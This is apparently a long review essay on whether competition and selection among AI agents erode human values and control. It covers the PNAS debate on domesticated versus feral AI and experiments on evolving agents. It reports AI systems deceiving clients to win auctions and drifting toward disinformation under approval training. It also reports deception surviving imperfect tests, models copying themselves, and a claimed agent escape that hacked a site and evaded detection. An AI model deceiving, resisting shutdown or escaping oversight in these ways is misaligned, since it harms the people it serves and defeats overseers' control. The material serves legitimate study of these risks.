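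Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature help animals attract mates, but uploads and AI agents can reproduce by copying. Second, they may have easier ways to prove what they are like. A bank already relies more on a borrower's accounts than on an expensive watch, and in future an auditor might inspect an agent's mind directly. Finally, future displays might be beautiful, but they might also have little value. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for status at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying huge amounts of property.

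The doubt about auditing is probably the most serious, though auditing would work better for some qualities than others. It is easy to check how much money an agent has, but a buyer may have to listen to a song to find out whether the agent can write an original one. This difficulty protects music only while someone wants to buy songs. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that mating displays reflect the minds of the animals that choose between them, and agents that cared only about growth would have little reason to choose beautiful ones.

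Beauty may also be useful without an audience. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who traced the enjoyment of beauty, music and jokes to "compression progress", the discovery of a simpler way to describe what one has perceived. On this account, a taste for beauty is a by-product of learning. An agent could have a taste for elegant proofs, if that helped it learn, but no interest in symphonies.

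### Cooperation and friendship

Competition often rewards cooperation. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by helping another agent, which gains 3. Biologists have found several ways for such behaviour to spread despite the helper's loss.

Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives also helps copies of itself. In the standard rule, help spreads if r × B is greater than C, where r measures how closely the two animals are related, B is what the relative gains and C is what the helper loses. If B is 3 and C is 1, help spreads between siblings, whose r is one half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), but not between cousins, whose r is one eighth (0.125 × 3 = 0.375). Two exact copies of a program have an r of 1, so they should help each other whenever the one being helped gains more than the helper loses.

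Unrelated agents can cooperate if they expect to meet again, because an agent that cheats may lose its partner's future help. In a simple model where a helper gives up 1 unit and its partner gains 3, cooperation can last if the chance of another meeting is above one in three. Reputation works in a similar way when future partners know how an agent has treated others.

All of this makes it likely that competitive agents would cooperate, but it doesn't protect everyone. An AI agent has most reason to help its own copies. Repeated dealings benefit an agent only if the other side has something to give back, and a person whose labour is worth less than the food she eats may have nothing. A reputation for kindness to such people could be valuable if others took it as a sign of honesty, but an agent that could inspect its partners' code would not need that sign. Carlsmith also doubts that the usefulness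 of cooperation would do much to protect the weak, because people are often not nice to them.

Friends care about each other for their own sake, which makes them more reliable than partners who recalculate their interests every day. Contracts and audits might provide the same reliability with fewer resources. Bostrom imagines that agents at war might instead use mind-scanning and control over their own motives to join an alliance permanently. Eudaemonic agents that made good deals with the winning side could then be safe forever. An agent that changed itself to want its allies to do well would have something close to a friend's loyalty, though it might feel no warmth and its loyalty might not extend to anyone outside the alliance.

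### Why there might be no single winner

The best design often depends on the surroundings, so competition need not end with one perfect design, though the argument for erosion can give that impression. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Bostrom allows for niches filled by single modules, by vast colonies of modules, or by minds as complex as ours but built quite differently.

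Success can also depend on what other agents do. Suppose agents meet in pairs over a prize worth 4. Two sharers split it, while a fighter takes all of it from a sharer. When two fighters meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 10 through injury, so they lose 3 each on average. Fighters do well when they are rare, but in a population of fighters, a sharer would do better by avoiding injury. The population settles at 40% fighters and 60% sharers, where both types gain 1.2 per meeting on average.

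With three types, there may be no stable winner. Raiders rob producers, guards defeat raiders, and producers outgrow guards because they don't spend resources on weapons. Each type can become common and then give way to the next. This cycle can keep all three alive for a long time, but if the guards die out while raiders are scarce, nothing will stop the raiders when their numbers grow again.

Variety among agents does not necessarily preserve other values, because fighters, sharers, raiders and guards might all want nothing except growth. A niche protects agents that love music only if agents that want only growth can't fill it just as efficiently. Music lovers might have such an advantage as composers, if loving music made them better at writing it, but probably not as accountants.

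### What a world of fitness-maximizers might contain

Carlsmith thinks people may be too quick to assume that a world of pure fitness-maximizers would be worthless. Such agents would be highly intelligent and possibly conscious, and they might feel some pleasure if pleasure is closely connected with getting what one wants. They would also keep adapting to each other, so their world might be more varied than one filled with identical paperclips. He suggests this world might be like nature today, which some people love and others find appalling.

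He is less convinced that beauty is just good function. A gazelle is beautiful and well adapted, but he doesn't find missiles very beautiful, and he thinks factories are only "okay". He worries more generally that two things that usually go together tend to stop doing so when something selects strongly for only one of them. For example, if employers could choose from billions of possible minds, the most productive ones might not be happy. There could also be a great deal of war and suffering.

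Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and want to bring it about. Carlsmith replies that selection could remove the desire to do good even if agents still knew what was good. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which mistakes made an agent more powerful. Intelligent agents would normally get the mathematics right, but strong selection for power might favour those with a blind spot there. Morality could be similar if acting on it put agents at a disadvantage. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be a mistake to count on the better possibilities.

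## Are AI systems under this kind of selection now?

A world of pure fitness-maximizers would emerge only after long, strong selection for growth, and writers disagree about whether such selection is acting on AI systems today. AI systems are certainly under selection in a broad sense, because models differ, newer ones inherit much from older ones, and companies copy the successful ones far more than the rest. But people still make nearly all the copies, and they mostly choose systems that do what people want. The dispute is about whether competition will override those choices and whether people will keep control of AI reproduction.

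### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects AI agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things. New agents will resemble earlier ones, since even developers who train a model from scratch reuse old data and methods. And some agents will spread more than others, because people copy, imitate or keep using the ones that perform best.

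Hendrycks then argues that this process will favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones. It will earn more whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices, so other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

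He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves and that nobody fully understands. This shift shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it doesn't show that AI systems have become more selfish.

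Hendrycks argues that competition leaves people little choice about which AI systems to build, even though they select them much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. If a company picks the safer of two agents and loses its customers to a less careful rival, the less safe agent spreads anyway. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and says that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection."

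He argues only that competition will produce AI systems that harm people, which could happen even if those systems kept some values besides fitness. An agent that is kind to other AIs but not to humans counts as selfish in his sense, and so might an agent that loves music.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody decides what reproduces.

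They describe the difference with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The table compares three populations on some of these dimensions.

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly engineers' plans and experiments |
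| Typical size of a genetic or design change | Small | Small | Often large |
| Source of inherited traits | Almost entirely parents | Almost entirely parents | Earlier models, including competitors' |
| Who controls reproduction | Nobody | Mostly breeders | Mostly developers and users |

By these measures, AI development is even less Darwinian than dog breeding. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to who does the selecting. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and say that animals "go feral" when they escape that control. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because companies decide which models to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

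Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition need not make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and how it works is hard to understand.

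A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people notice bad behaviour. Suppose the number of copies of a rule-breaking agent would grow 5% more each month than the number of copies of an honest one, but people catch and withdraw a share q of the rule-breakers' copies each month. The rule-breaker gains ground only if

1.05 × (1 − q) > 1

which means that q must be below about 4.8%. A plane crash is almost impossible to hide, so unsafe airlines lose passengers. Small frauds by an AI agent could be much harder to detect, and if people caught only 1% of the copies each month, Hendrycks would be right about which agent spreads.

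Domestication is a better reply to Hendrycks's argument about selfishness than to the argument for value erosion. A farmer who keeps only the hens that lay the most eggs isn't selecting for selfishness, but she isn't preserving anything the hens enjoy either. Under domestication, an AI agent's values other than fitness survive only if they are useful or someone is willing to pay for them.

### Whether AI systems have anything at stake

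Some writers think today's AI systems have no values of their own to lose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that a living organism must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and that natural selection has given it a drive to do so. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their instructions. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), adds that deception in nature benefits the deceiver's genes. A moth with a misleading wing pattern leaves more descendants, but he thinks that whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

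If users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to make the next model flatter them too. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such selection could work on whole models. Developers keep some models, abandon others, and use some as the basis for new ones. If success in use makes a model more likely to have successors, the population of models meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, whether or not any model has the goal of producing successors.

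Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's contrary view that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". But selection can act at both levels. *Task Ecologies* treats training adjustments as part of a model's development, like an animal's growth before birth. It counts the choice of which finished model to build on as selection.

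### The 2026 exchange on evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The blogger "prior probability" dates the paper to 20 April 2026 in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It describes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

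The paper recognises that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. But the paper questions whether the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), it notes that people breed animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. By contrast, the paper says, developers will select AI for greater cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control."

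Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about agents that can run code and spend money. He has a stronger case that greater ability doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. But the risk the paper describes is that people would be less able to correct whatever wishes an agent did have.

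The two sides also disagree about whether foresight makes evolution less dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an institute connected with the paper, says that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Steels finds the potential speed "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich think design makes the process less Darwinian, and they expect advanced AI systems that improve themselves to direct their own evolution. That evolution could still be dangerous to people who had lost control of it. It also would not rule out value erosion, since even deliberately designed successors can converge on high fitness, as in Harris's model.

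Boudry first responded to the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette on 19 May 2026. PNAS published a shorter version, *Domesticated, not feral*, on 2 July, the same day as *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that even controlled breeding could go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times.

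Boudry answers that breeders selected animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a flawed AI system could spread around the world far faster than the offspring of a badly bred animal.

Müller and colleagues also think that deception could give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain the ability to reproduce. They cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they want regulation before there is proof that the danger is close. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, citing people who died from coal pollution because their countries had rejected nuclear power.

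On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggested a way to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems measurable. An assessor would check whether a system

- can create new instances of itself
- keeps changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code
- has ways of producing new variants
- faces pressures that reward some variants over others
- can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

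Developers would also keep lineage records, so that an inspector could trace an agent's instructions, memory and modifications back to earlier versions. Many coding agents that save notes and start other agents probably have several of these properties already. But Rana and Singh don't explain how much of each property would be too much. Their proposed thresholds are rules without numbers, such as forbidding agents to acquire cloud computers by themselves and requiring developers to test that agents can be shut down.

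Both sides of the PNAS exchange agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI agents would be dangerous and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether selection by many competing people still counts as control, whether that control can last as AI becomes more capable, and how soon it might fail.

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. The outcome would depend on how many surviving copies each escaped copy left. If each made four copies and defenders deleted 80% of them before they could reproduce, each would leave an average of 0.8 surviving copies and the outbreak would die out. But a variant that defenders caught only 40% of the time would leave an average of 2.4 and spread. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which favor resistant bacteria if they don't kill all the bacteria. Boudry accepts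 the comparison but expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt the feral ones.

### Who controls AI reproduction in late 2026

A few companies decide which of the most capable models to train, release and retire. Their customers influence those decisions through what they buy, and also choose which models to keep running. This is mostly a breeder scenario, though the companies compete with each other.

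Developers lose much of that control when they publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy or alter the model, and the developer can't recall it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In one family of 147 models, IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Some models on the site had a more permissive licence than their parent, occasionally in breach of the parent's terms.

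In their original paper, Müller and colleagues called such an environment "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people in the Middle Ages made their own choices about which crops and dogs to breed, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems would evolve towards a single selfish type. Müller and colleagues had also warned that even if a company selected for docility, platforms using its models might select for skill at evading filters, and adversaries for skill at attack. Boudry accepts this but blames the intentions of the people who do the selecting, not blind evolution. He may be right, but that would not reduce the harm to the victims.

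The Hugging Face records support Boudry's view that people direct much of the change. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected if traits are inherited. But two models adapted from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its offspring. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes were frequent and tended to go in the same direction, for example from support for many languages towards English only. In the Price equation's terms, much of this may be transmission rather than selection. The records cover labels, licences and documentation, so they don't show whether the models' goals are changing.

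Some traits spread without anyone deciding to copy them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat showed some users an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting easily produced similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Developers now usually modify their products to prevent this behaviour, so people still selected against it, but only after it had spread.

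AI systems are also doing more of the work of creating their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks of this length that staff gave them in October, compared with 23% in March.

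These figures measure how much of the work AI systems do, not how much authority they have over reproduction. Claude did its share under human supervision, and OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over. A farmhand can do most of the work on a stud farm while the owner decides which horses to breed. But if the owner no longer understands the farmhand's recommendations and always accepts them, her control is only formal. AI companies could gradually come to rely on their systems' recommendations in the same way, without any system escaping.

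AI systems may already have briefly escaped human control. If a commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* is right, an agent system that used OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, hacked Hugging Face and started a series of short-lived working environments to avoid detection. But blind selection could begin only if such systems left copies that differed in heritable ways and kept reproducing. Neither the commenter nor Müller and colleagues describe a population that has done so outside the laboratory.

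### A small part of the possible designs

Selection can only favour designs that exist, and developers have tried very few. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies can do it, and smaller developers often start from those companies' models or train on their outputs. The first AI systems much more capable than people will therefore probably descend from today's models and resemble them in some ways. If today's models care about people, or at least behave as if they do, that could matter more than which traits competition would favour in a random sample of all possible minds.

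Some evidence supports this kind of dependence on the past. A founder effect occurs when a population inherits the peculiarities of the few individuals that started it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) finds such effects in how the ability to handle both images and text developed among models on Hugging Face. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* similarly argues that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely than wolves to be friendly, because people bred their ancestors. People have also shaped every existing AI system, though some systems might go feral.

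How long this protection lasts depends on whether pure growers are rare or absent. If they have a constant advantage, starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only doubles the time they need to reach 99% of the population. If nobody ever builds a pure grower and none arises by accident, they never take over.

The high cost of training makes it harder to build a new model, but not to alter an agent based on an existing one. Someone could write instructions that told an agent to spread copies of those instructions, and try thousands of versions without training anything. Building new systems from existing models could also preserve faults. If the few leading models shared a tendency to deceive their testers, most systems derived from them might inherit it.

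### Selection among companies and states

Competition could still erode people's values even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues, like Dafoe, argue that institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people, and will have less reason to do so as AI replaces human workers, officials and artists. They argue that decision-makers who resist this replacement will eventually lose out to those who don't.

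Suppose two companies of equal size use the same obedient AI. One has people review every important decision and grows 5% a year, while the other leaves the decisions to the AI and grows 8% a year. After 50 years the second company is about four times as large as the first. Human review now covers a smaller share of their combined business, even though neither company's AI has disobeyed anyone.

Companies mostly grow, merge or fail, and don't produce offspring that inherit their habits. Boudry and Friederich list the growth of empires and societies without clear reproduction as a marginal case of natural selection. The lack of reproduction makes little difference to value erosion, which depends on the share of resources that each way of running an organization controls. Companies also imitate their successful rivals, so a practice can spread even if no company closes.

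According to Kulveit and colleagues, similar pressures affect governments and culture. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work, and so have less reason to represent them. Ideas that badly harmed their believers have tended to disappear when their communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human believers. The pressures could also reinforce each other. If voters tried to protect human jobs, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend money to change voters' minds.

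People might remain rich while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they can't afford enough food, land or energy. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, so people might not notice it in time to respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long pause in progress would give governments time to adapt. The scenarios also assume that owners of obedient AI wouldn't use it to negotiate and enforce limits on competition. Kulveit and colleagues think coordination would become harder because governments could use AI to influence what their citizens believe.

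They also note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, so earlier waves of automation did not push people out of the economy. A large and lasting fall in that share would be evidence that AI is different, but not conclusive evidence, because people could lose their wages and still have their votes and property. AI systems could also take over the decisions without any fall in people's wages.

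## What happens when AI agents are made to compete and evolve?

Researchers have made programs compete and reproduce in experiments since 1990. The early programs had nothing resembling values, but the experiments show whether competition to reproduce must end with a single type of program. Recent experiments use language models, and most test what happens to accuracy, honesty or cooperation when success depends on something else.

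### Parasites and complexity in Tierra and Avida

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in 1990, small programs shared a block of computer memory. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. The system gave every program some processor time, introduced occasional random errors, and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. Nobody scored the programs, so a program's fitness was how fast it made copies of itself.

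Programs in Tierra became shorter, because shorter programs take less time to copy, but the shortest program that could reproduce didn't simply fill the system. Parasites also appeared. A typical parasite had only 45 instructions because it lacked copying code, and it reproduced by running a neighbour's. Parasites couldn't take over completely, because they needed hosts. Resistant hosts then spread, followed by programs that took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Some of their descendants could reproduce only among close relatives, and new cheats evolved to exploit them.

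In Tierra, as with fighters and sharers, the best design depended on which other designs were present, so competition did not converge on one. But every program, host or parasite, did nothing except reproduce.

Avida, a similar system that Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and others began to develop in 1993, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in 2003 that the hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. In later experiments, host programs evolved more complex operations if they had to resist parasites. Longer programs take more time to copy, but complexity lasted in Avida because it brought enough processor time or protection to make up for that.

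### A market that charged for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues tested what happens to a costly ability that earns nothing. All 20 agents used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each had different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and went bankrupt if its starting balance of 1,000 fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that survivor's instructions "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had information about the payments.

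The researchers ran the market ten times under each of two rules. One rule fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charged 1 unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word) and ignored errors. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, without money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random.

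| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Both markets were harsh. In one, an agent that was right 37% of the time earned 100 units a round and paid an average of 315 in fines, so it would go bankrupt in about five rounds. It needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the other, an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The average agent still used 160 in the last round, so it was losing money, though more slowly than its ancestors.

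Accuracy collapsed in the second market as a side effect of selection for short answers. Agents that wrote out their arithmetic used more tokens and made fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. By the end, surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

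Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, which had rewriting but no selection. This was perhaps because the rewriting model tended to add detail, but with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, about half of the improvement in the first market may have come from rewriting, which would be transmission in the Price equation. In the second market, selection overcame the same tendency and left accuracy 57 percentage points below the neutral level.

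Selection also removed most lineages quickly. When tokens cost money, descendants of the leading founder made up 93% of the final population on average, and in eight of the ten runs every agent descended from one founder. The leading founder's share was 47% when errors were fined and 32% in the neutral condition.

Accuracy declined because it used up resources and brought nothing in return, which is a small-scale example of the second premise of the argument for value erosion. But customers rarely pay the same for wrong answers as for right ones. The careful agents from the first market used 283 more tokens than the hasty ones from the second, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged for tokens and also fined errors, careful agents would do better whenever the fine exceeded 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units, so the fine of 500 would have been enough. Pilgrim and colleagues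 accept that inaccurate agents would do worse where people check their work, but point out that in some fields nobody checks.

The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so none of them could have decided to give short answers until its rivals were gone and careful ones afterwards, as a patient agent might do to protect its values.

### Winning by misleading people

In other experiments, agents do learn from competition. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents study an auction they had taken part in and rewrite their own strategies. Two agents bid for a contract, and a third, the client, chose between them based only on what they said. An auditor then compared their statements with the facts. In one of the 50 scenarios, neither bidder can honestly promise what the client wants, which is a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would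 accept $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but wants $6,500.

The next table shows how six models behaved before and after one rewrite, when their instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% | 4% → 20% |
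| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% | 6% → 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% | 4% → 36% |

All six models made false statements more often after the rewrite. But they had already made them in at least 84% of sessions, so the rewrite strengthened an existing tendency. The improvement in win rates is hard to interpret because the earlier rates match those from auctions in which each bidder sent only one message. Neither bidder won more than 10% of those auctions, although the client was supposed to choose one of the two.

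In a smaller comparison, with three models and ten scenarios, the initial instructions allowed deception and the researchers varied the advice agents received for the rewrite. Without any advice, Gemini made false statements in 82% of its turns. When the researchers advised agents to stay honest because being caught would ruin their reputation, Gemini's rate fell to about 40% and it won every auction. But with this advice, Gemini and Kimi told more than five falsehoods per session, compared with fewer than four without any advice.

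Strategies that agents developed after advice to deceive worked better in unfamiliar situations. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with these strategies, while Qwen won 67% of the time after advice to be honest. Agents that had not rewritten their strategies won 11% to 22% of the time, so rewriting after honesty advice still made an agent much more competitive.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't show that deception is stable in this sense, because it had one rewrite and no population in which strategies could spread. Harris's theorem on deception does concern competition between lineages, but it assumes that deception benefits the deceiver. In these auctions it did so partly because the client never found out who had broken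 a promise.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the models themselves to win approval. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, based on real product descriptions, biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message. One method then trained each model on the version most of them preferred, and a second also trained it to predict their comments. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, detected harmful content before and after training with the second method.

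| Type of harm | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

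Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them by less than two percentage points, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A reader who can't check such a detail may find it attractive. The gains in approval were also modest, since the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. Real people's preferences were similar to those of the simulated people, and they chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases.

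Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became more popular and contained less disinformation, so training for approval does not always make a model less truthful.

### Selection by imperfect tests

People who choose between AI systems can see how the systems perform in tests, but not everything they will do afterwards. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this problem with an abstract simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated AI holds a collection of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value v, which measures how much good or harm it does, and a signal a, which measures how good it looks to a tester. In the simplest version, the two are related by

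a = ρ × v + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is random noise and v and e both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ measures how well the tests detect true value. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but looks good, meaning that v is below zero and a is above it. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1.

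The AIs then reproduce according to their test results. When ρ was 0, deceptive beliefs rose to about 35% of the total, because testers favoured beliefs that looked good, whether or not those beliefs were harmful. When ρ was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained and the average true value rose to about 0.4. Without mutation, stricter selection mostly made the population settle sooner and had little effect on where it settled.

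The first formula also helps explain why accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens. When selection raises the average signal by one unit, it raises the average true value by only ρ units. If ρ is negative, selection lowers the average true value. That market rewarded short answers, which tended to have low accuracy.

In a more complex version, Eicher allowed mutation. Under strong selection, final test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Eicher also tried improving the tests. Making the signal follow true value more closely reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Adding questions about common deceptive beliefs reduced the average true value when done on its own. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised the average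 true value without lowering test scores.

These results depend on numbers Eicher chose, and nobody knows how large ρ is for real safety tests. But the simulation illustrates the warning by Müller and colleagues that even controlled breeding of AI could go wrong.

### When cooperation pays

Competition can also make agents more generous. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation. Each donor could see what its recipient had last given and how earlier partners in the chain had behaved. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued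 for ten generations.

The results differed greatly between models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, donations and average wealth tended to rise over the generations. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell slightly in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to reduce a recipient's, Claude agents became richer, while Gemini agents punished each other in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

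Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation might need to start above some threshold. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. So part of the rise in generosity may have come from how Claude rewrites strategies, but the experiment had no neutral condition to measure this.

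Later studies used newer models but different games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and agents with each attitude then competed in populations of 12. Agents that earned more points were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until only one attitude remained.

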